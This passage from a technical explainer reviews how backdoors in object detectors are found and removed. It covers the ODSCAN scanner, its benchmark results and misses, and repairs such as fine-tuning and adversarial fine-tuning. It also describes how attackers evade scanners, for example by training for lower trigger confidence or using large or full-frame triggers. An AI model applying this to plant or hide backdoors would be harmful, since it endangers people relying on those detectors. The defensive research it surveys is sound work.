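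For each pair, the program then searches for a patch, trying positions on and around the victim object. Cheng and colleagues found that triggers in many TrojAI models work only near the victim. Triggers that worked farther away also worked nearby, so the program doesn't need to search the rest of the image.

At first, all the boxes near the victim count equally. After about 20 rounds, the program multiplies each box's loss by its current probability for the target class. A box at 0.4 then has 400 times the weight of one at 0.001, so the search concentrates on the few boxes that the backdoor affects. This serves the same purpose as Django's bell curve but has no extra parameters to adjust.

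The shape of the patch also matters because some triggers in round 13 worked only in their exact form, for example as a red square but not a red triangle. NIST also allowed the same polygon to turn one class into a different class depending on where it lay on the object. Cheng and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct position, size and target class for a grey triangle, but the patch it produced rarely worked.

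ODSCAN therefore searches within a small square and cuts a polygon out of it with four straight lines, whose positions it can adjust. A sharp edge would give the optimisation no direction, so the program uses a steep but smooth curve:

H(v) = ½ · tanh(γ · v) + ½

The value v is positive on one side of a line and negative on the other. With γ = 10, H is 0.98 at v = 0.2 and 0.02 at v = −0.2. Multiplying the H values for the four lines gives a mask close to 1 inside the polygon and close to 0 outside. With this mask, ODSCAN reconstructed the grey triangle closely enough to activate the backdoor in every test image.

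In the last step, the program flags the model if a patch succeeds in at least 60% of the images and the detector's average confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. Cheng and colleagues chose these thresholds using TrojAI's training models, where the reconstructed patches succeeded about 42% of the time on clean models and 85% on backdoored ones.

They also removed each part of the method in turn and tested it on 12 clean and 12 backdoored models:

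| Version | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11 | 1 | 449 |
| All class pairs | 11 | 2 | 8,565 |
| No polygon shapes | 6 | 1 | 463 |
| Equal weight for all boxes | 9 | 1 | 510 |
| No confidence limit | 12 | 4 | 444 |

Leaving out the polygon shapes reduced the method's performance the most, but this result depends on TrojAI's use of polygon triggers. The shapes would not help if an attacker used a photo of a mug as the trigger.

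### ODSCAN's results and its record on SSD

ODSCAN won TrojAI's round 13 with a ROC-AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the runner-up, and took about 431 seconds per model. In round 10, it came second with 0.951, behind a program that reached 0.963. Reese and colleagues credit ODSCAN's team with 0.96 and a cross-entropy of 0.17 in round 10, but Cheng and colleagues give those values for their best competitor. One of the two attributions is probably wrong, unless the team later submitted a better program. Either way, the methods were close in round 10, and ODSCAN's advantage was that it stayed accurate when the models and triggers became more varied.

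Cheng and colleagues report two totals, 594 and 694 models. Only the larger includes the 100 models they trained themselves, 30 clean and 70 backdoored, which they used to test global misclassification and triggers made up of ordinary objects. Their main comparison by architecture covers only the 265 models in the training sets of the two TrojAI rounds. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

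| Detector | Training images | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | COCO | 34 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| SSD | Synthetic traffic signs | 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| SSD | Aerial photos | 6 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Faster R-CNN | All three | 54 of 55 | 3 of 60 |
| DETR | Synthetic traffic signs | 15 of 15 | 0 of 16 |

Of the three architectures, ODSCAN performed worst on SSD. It found 54 of 59 backdoored SSD models (92%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 clean ones (8%). These figures also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because Cheng and colleagues set the thresholds for success and confidence using TrojAI training models. The competition scores come from models they had not seen.

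ODSCAN did better on the SSD models that its developers trained. It detected all ten models backdoored for global misclassification and all 20 with combinations of objects as triggers, without a false alarm. The developers also trained 20 SSD300 models on KITTI, a dataset of real street scenes. Ten were clean, and ten had a backdoor whose trigger made them classify pedestrians as cars. ODSCAN classified 19 of the 20 models correctly. This is the most relevant test for a buyer of a street camera, but 20 models and one kind of backdoor are not enough to estimate an error rate.

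The backdoors in these tests were strong, with the TrojAI triggers succeeding more than 90% of the time, according to Cheng and colleagues. In *BadDet+*, by contrast, deleting annotations alone made only 35% of triggered objects disappear on FCOS. Even if ODSCAN reconstructed such a trigger perfectly, its success rate would fall below the 60% threshold, and the program would report the model as clean.

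### Patches that fool clean models

Even in a detector with no backdoor, the search can find a patch that changes an object's predicted class in many images. Cheng and colleagues call these natural adversarial patches and report that many of them succeed more than half the time. One such patch made a clean model from round 13 classify one kind of traffic sign as another in 60% of cases. The two signs looked alike, and the patch covered part of the difference.

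Patch size does little to distinguish planted triggers from natural patches, which can be just as small, so ODSCAN relies on the model's confidence in the target class. In a comparison of five reconstructed triggers and five natural patches, this confidence averaged over 0.95 for the triggers and 0.8 for the natural patches. Ten patches are a small sample for choosing a limit, and ODSCAN's limit of 0.8 equals the average for natural patches. However, a natural patch causes a false alarm only if it also succeeds often enough.

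An attacker can also train the backdoor to produce lower confidence. Cheng and colleagues trained SSD300 models in which the triggered object was meant to get a confidence of 0.8, 0.6 or 0.51. The reconstructed patches worked every time, with confidences of 0.73, 0.57 and 0.50. These are all below ODSCAN's limit of 0.8, so all three models would pass as clean under its standard rule. Cheng and colleagues still conclude that ODSCAN withstands this attack, because the corresponding confidence on a clean model was only 0.002. A lower limit would catch the three models, but more natural patches would also exceed it.

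Shen and colleagues tried the same attack on Django, which detected the models trained for confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 but missed the one trained for 0.51. That backdoor still succeeded in 57% of cases when they counted only detections with confidence above 0.6. An attacker who knows the scanner can therefore evade it by training for lower confidence and still have a usable backdoor.

Reese and colleagues found natural weaknesses of this kind across the TrojAI programme and traced them to shortcuts in the training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. They note that an attacker can exploit these weaknesses as well as planted ones. A patch that reliably hides people is a good reason for a buyer to reject a model, whoever is to blame, but it is much weaker as evidence against the supplier.

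### Triggers that the search misses

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent, as Reese and colleagues acknowledge. ODSCAN's results depend heavily on the size of the square in which it searches. It detected 11 of 12 backdoored models with a square 6% as wide as the image, five at 12%, and three at 25%. TrojAI's triggers were usually 5% to 10% as wide as the image. With a wider square, the program can produce more patches that don't match the trigger's exact form.

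This makes the bear T-shirt a difficult case, since it covers much of the wearer's body. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a trigger reliably shifted the box of a traffic sign only if it covered the whole sign. A patch that covered part of the sign worked half the time, and ODSCAN missed the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues argue that such poisoning is not legitimate because the trigger hides too much of the object, but an attacker could still use it.

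ODSCAN can also miss faint patterns that cover the whole image. In one SSD300 model, the real trigger worked 99.4% of the time, but ODSCAN's best patch worked only 10% of the time. When Cheng and colleagues removed the restriction to polygons, ODSCAN found a pattern that worked every time. A tester who suspects a full-frame trigger like the one in *AnywhereDoor* should also run the search without that restriction.

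Sometimes the program doesn't try the right pair of classes. In a model that reported the trigger itself as an object, none of the 30 random patches per class resembled the trigger, so the true target class didn't stand out. It stood out with 500 patches per class.

*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports the most serious failure. In the paper's main test, ODSCAN classified every model as clean, including all 216 backdoored ones. ODSCAN first chooses pairs of victim and target classes, then searches for a local effect. It is poorly suited to these backdoors because they flood the output with detections, remove all detections or change the class of every object, so there is no single pair to find.

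That explanation can't be complete, because ODSCAN detected global misclassification in the models that Cheng and colleagues trained. Its mean ROC-AUC was also only 0.58 across 18 further settings, some of which used attacks with a clear victim or target class. If six of those settings were attacks on the whole scene and ODSCAN scored 0.5 on them, it averaged about 0.62 on the other 12.

The same paper, which proposes a test called DistScan, gives two more reasons. According to the paper, ODSCAN allows only single-colour patches, which can't reproduce a chessboard, and its search becomes unmanageable when the trigger's size, shape and style are all unknown. Raising the number of optimisation steps from 30 to 100 did not help. The claim about colour conflicts with the ODSCAN paper, which gives formulas that let every pixel vary and reports the reconstruction of a picture of a traffic sign,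 although the program was told the target class in that test. The second reason is more convincing, because ODSCAN's settings suit TrojAI's triggers and a buyer can't know whether an attacker's trigger is similar.

### Scanning one SSD MobileNetV1

The tester first needs a version of the model for which they can compute gradients. The code Cheng and colleagues released is written for PyTorch and uses SSD300 as its example, while SSD MobileNetV1 usually comes as a TensorFlow file. The tester would have to convert a phone version back into a trainable form, as Wei and colleagues did for models from Android apps.

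The released code also has no scanner for disappearance attacks, so the tester would have to add one. SSD300 has an explicit background score, so the program can use background as the target class. The stock SSD MobileNetV1 scores each class separately, so the tester has to replace the usual loss with one that pushes down every class score for the boxes over the object. The search must read all 1,917 boxes before the confidence filter and NMS discard any.

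Reconstructing the trigger also requires clean images. Cheng and colleagues assume about 20 per class, or 1,600 for COCO's 80 classes, and Shen and colleagues used ten per class. COCO's public photos can supply most of them, regardless of who trained the model. The images should not come from the model's supplier, who could choose photos that make the backdoor hard to find.

The program then ranks the pairs of classes and searches for a patch for each of the top five. ODSCAN took about four minutes for each SSD300 trained on COCO, and SSD MobileNetV1 needs roughly a thirtieth of the computation per image. The tester therefore has time to try 500 random patches per class and several patch sizes. Squares of 9, 18 and 36 pixels would match the 3%, 6% and 12% widths in Cheng and colleagues' test. The released code uses 32 pixels by default, which would be too large for many of TrojAI's triggers.

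More searches also mean more false alarms. If a single scan wrongly flags 8% of clean SSD models, at least one of six independent scans would flag about 39% of them. Scans of the same model are not independent, so the real rate should be lower. Even so, a tester who tries every setting and reports only the most suspicious patch will wrongly flag many clean models.

The limits of 60% and 0.8 may not suit this model either, because it is much less accurate on COCO than the TrojAI models were on their synthetic signs, and its scores come from a different function. The tester should run the same scan on at least one clean SSD MobileNetV1, then test any suspicious patch on both models by pasting it into new photos. If the patch also fools the clean model, it is probably a natural weakness. If it works only on the suspect model, a backdoor becomes more likely, though two clean models can also have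 different weaknesses.

The scan is much simpler for the detector that lan2720 configured to find only hands. The tester looks for just two changes, from hand to background and from background to hand, so the tester can skip ranking pairs and needs only about 20 photos of hands and some photos without hands. Unlike DistScan, trigger inversion can therefore test a detector with a single class.

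## Removing a backdoor once it is found

A team that has found a backdoor can train a new model on checked data, fine-tune the existing model on clean images, or try to repair the part that holds the backdoor. Only training a new model gets rid of all the suspect weights. Reese and colleagues conclude that no method is yet certain to remove a backdoor completely from a model without harming its normal performance.

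Retraining SSD MobileNetV1 is practical, but the team has to start from a checkpoint the attacker could not have altered and remove the poisoned images. Those images are much easier to find once the trigger is known. However, deleting them can leave a class with no examples. If the attacker put a patch on every hair dryer in the dataset, the team needs new photos of hair dryers. If a dishonest contractor wrote training code that adds the trigger to images in memory, the team has to replace that code instead.

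A buyer who has only the model file can't retrain it on the original data. They can look for another model or try to repair this one.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new images, usually in smaller steps. Chan and colleagues tested whether it removes a backdoor by training detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC images. The table shows attack success rates.

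| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The rates before fine-tuning come from COCO test images and the rates after it from VOC, so the differences only roughly measure the effect of fine-tuning. Even so, after fine-tuning, generation attacks worked almost as well as before, while misclassification attacks mostly stopped working.

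Chan and colleagues attribute this to what the network had to learn for each attack. In the generation attack, it only memorised the trigger. In the disappearance attack, the trigger cancels the features of a person, and people look the same in both datasets. Misclassification depends on the features of many other classes, some of which differ between the datasets. For example, VOC's "tv" class includes computers and laptops, while COCO lists laptops separately. After fine-tuning, the trigger made the detector label only 5% of televisions as people, but still 38% of cars.

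If this explanation is right, the backdoor faded because the classes changed, not simply because the new images were clean. More of the backdoor may survive if a buyer fine-tunes on street photos with the same definition of "car".

Replacing the last layer probably won't remove the backdoor either. VOC has fewer classes than COCO, so Chan and colleagues presumably had to replace or resize the layer that scores the classes. The generation backdoor still survived, which suggests that earlier layers already turn the trigger into features resembling those of a person.

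*BadDet+* tested much smaller repairs. Its researchers fine-tuned backdoored traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, with ten random selections of each size. They used ordinary fine-tuning and a version with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

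w ← w − η · ∇L(w + ρ · g/‖g‖), with g = ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate and ρ is the distance. For a single weight of 0.1 and a loss of w², the ordinary gradient is 0.2. With ρ = 0.5, SAM uses the gradient at 0.6, which is 1.2, so the weight moves six times as far. Larger steps could help because a backdoored detector already has a low loss on clean images, so ordinary fine-tuning changes its weights little.

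Even with 100 images, more than 40% of triggered signs still disappeared in most settings after attempted removal. Misclassification backdoors also remained a serious threat, except when SAM was used on an FCOS detector with a plain *BadDet* backdoor.

### Cleaning the input instead

A team could leave the model unchanged and try to destroy the trigger in each image. *BadDet+* tests JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, on FCOS and DINO. No quality setting made the attacks much less successful without substantially reducing clean accuracy. At the best setting for defending against misclassification attacks, more than 60% still succeeded. The trigger was a plain blue square, and plain patches tend to survive compression.

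Damaging the image more heavily disrupts the trigger more but also makes the detector less accurate. When Zeng and colleagues blurred images for a YOLOv5 with a disappearance backdoor, the attack's success rate fell to 34.5%, but mAP nearly halved. Their full cleaning method restores the image afterwards, but 12% to 35% of attacks on COCO still succeeded when the trigger was a picture of a Pokéball. Any such method also leaves the backdoor in the model, so a single frame containing the trigger can activate it if that frame bypasses the cleaning step.

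### Resetting one stage of Faster R-CNN

*Towards Robust Object Detection* (Zhang, 2024) proposes module inconsistency analysis, the method called MIA in the comparison with DistScan. Both stages of Faster R-CNN score each region, so if a backdoor affects mainly one stage, the two scores should disagree more when the trigger is present.

The program takes the absolute difference between the two scores for every region, drops the negligible differences and averages the rest. For Faster R-CNN, the average was 0.55 without a backdoor and 0.67 with one, and the program flags any average above 0.58. The test requires images containing the trigger, so it suits a team that has already recovered the trigger. To repair the model, the program resets the more inconsistent stage to random values and fine-tunes the whole network on clean images.

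Zhang tested this on four two-stage detectors with the zero-size-box disappearance attack. For the basic Faster R-CNN, mAP on triggered images rose from 8.8% to 28.5%, compared with 14.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract's "improvement of 90%" appears to be the relative increase from 14.9% to 28.5%, not a share of backdoors removed. The abstract also reports a loss of clean accuracy of less than 4%, but the detailed results show losses of 5.2 to 7.6 points.

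The results for triggered images are also hard to believe. For each repaired detector, each of the six accuracy scores is the same on clean and triggered images to three decimal places. Yet when Luo and colleagues put the same kind of white patch on every object, even detectors without a backdoor lost two to four points. The repair may well work, but these figures are not a reliable measure of its effect.

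The method can't run on SSD MobileNetV1, which predicts classes and boxes in one pass and so has no second stage to compare. A team could still reset and retrain the layers that predict classes, but the backdoor could return if it is in the backbone, as the fine-tuning results suggest.

### Why pruning does not carry over

Fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image classifiers, removes the channels that are least active on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. It assumes that a backdoor uses channels that ordinary images rarely activate.

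Pruning does not transfer directly from image classifiers to detectors. According to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, pruning methods assume that each image has a single label, whereas a detector makes many predictions per image. Chan and colleagues add that the user needs triggered images and knowledge of the attacker's goal to judge how much to prune, and that pruning can reduce a detector's accuracy. Most pruning methods are also designed for the channels of a convolutional network, so they do not transfer easily to transformers, but this is not a problem for SSD MobileNetV1, which is convolutional.

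Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, who had earlier written *BadDet+*, pruned FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO at thresholds from 10% to 90% in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026). Misclassification fell below 50% only at thresholds above 50% for YOLOv5, 60% for DINO and 70% for FCOS. By then the detectors had lost much of their clean accuracy, and they were failing to detect objects rather than recognising the triggered ones correctly. Pruning made disappearance attacks worse, because a damaged detector misses more objects.

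Pruning would probably harm SSD MobileNetV1 sooner than these larger detectors, because it has little capacity to spare on COCO.

### A repair that works on single-shot detectors

Adversarial fine-tuning, which Dunnett and colleagues propose in the same paper, is the most promising repair for a single-shot detector. It needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, annotated images, but not the trigger. It searches for weaknesses that a backdoor might use and trains the detector to resist them.

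It first picks an object that the detector finds correctly. Within that object's box, it searches for a faint change, at most 3% of the brightness range per pixel, that makes the detector fail. The defender may not know whether the attacker wanted a wrong class or a missing object, so the search tries to lower two losses:

misclassification: softplus(τ − s_wrong)

disappearance: softplus(s_max − τ)

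Here τ is the detector's confidence threshold, s_wrong is the highest score for a wrong class, and s_max is the highest score for any class. The function softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ) rises smoothly with t. The program gives more weight to the lower loss. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, neither loss can get more than about 73% of the weight, so the search always optimises for both effects. Another term favours a single wrong class over several weak ones.

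The program then fine-tunes the detector on the original and the altered image, with the correct annotations and an extra loss:

softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_wrong − τ)

The correction raises the score of the true class and lowers the scores of the others. It applies only to boxes matched to the chosen object, because thousands of background boxes would otherwise dilute its effect.

Dunnett and colleagues used 500 clean VOC images or 100 clean traffic-sign images. The table gives medians over the three detectors and three attacks. Two of the attacks change an object's class, and the third hides the object.

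| Repair | Attack success, VOC | Attack success, signs | Clean mAP kept, VOC | Clean mAP kept, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 94.5% | 72.2% | 98% | 105% |
| Fine-tuning with SAM | 94.8% | 65.3% | 100% | 93% |
| Pruning | 96.7% | 87.0% | 72% | 102% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.7% | 74.7% | 97% | 107% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 16.3% | 3.7% | 90% | 91% |

The gain is large, but the medians don't show that the repair works less well against disappearance attacks. These still succeeded in 37.9% of cases on VOC and 25.1% on signs, compared with 12.6% and 1.4% for misclassification attacks. A team that has recovered the trigger knows which effect it has and can choose the repair method to suit. For disappearance on signs, a simpler search that only maximises the classification loss, used without the extra repair loss, cut the success rate to 9.1%. On VOC, every version left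 the disappearance rate between 36% and 40%.

The method also worked with fewer images. The median success rate was 26.9% with 125 VOC images and 10.8% with 25 sign images. At the published speed for FCOS, 30 passes over 500 images take a little over an hour on an H100 graphics card.

The results on FCOS and YOLOv5 are encouraging for SSD MobileNetV1, since all three are single-shot convolutional networks. But the best settings differed between detectors, and Dunnett and colleagues chose them by measuring success with the real trigger. A team working on SSD would have to choose settings using the trigger it recovered, or practise on a copy that it backdoored itself. The method does not cover generation attacks, which survived Chan and colleagues' fine-tuning almost intact.

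A team that has recovered the trigger can also paste it into clean photos, keep the correct annotations, and train the detector on the results. SSD's hard negative mining should help against generation attacks, because it will select a high-confidence false detection as a negative example, provided the image contains at least one annotated object. Training with a recovered trigger has worked on image classifiers, but nobody seems to have published a test on a detector.

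### Testing the repaired model

After any repair, the team should measure attack success and clean accuracy again on photos it did not use for the repair, with the recovered trigger and the same controls as before. Accuracy per class matters because a repair that lowers mAP by 10% may lower accuracy on one class by far more.

A backdoor may remain even after a good test result. If the trigger fails on all 200 objects tested, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The recovered patch may also only approximate the attacker's trigger, and the attacker may have planted other triggers.

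Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that other patterns can still activate a backdoor in an image classifier after a repair has largely disabled the original trigger. They measured how the original trigger shifts a network's internal features on average, then searched for other faint patterns that cause the same shift and the same wrong class. After repair with a method called BAN, the original trigger worked 8% to 21% of the time on the small images of CIFAR-10, but the new patterns worked 74% to 87% of the time. After another method, NAD, the original trigger worked 7% to 10% of the time and the new patterns 63% to 85%.

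These figures probably overstate the danger from the backdoor. The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of the brightness range, which is often enough to fool a network that has never had a backdoor. It also computed a separate pattern for each image, so the results do not show that a printed sticker would work. Even so, they show that a failed trigger is weak evidence that a model is clean, so the team should run trigger inversion again on the repaired detector, and on a clean one for comparison.
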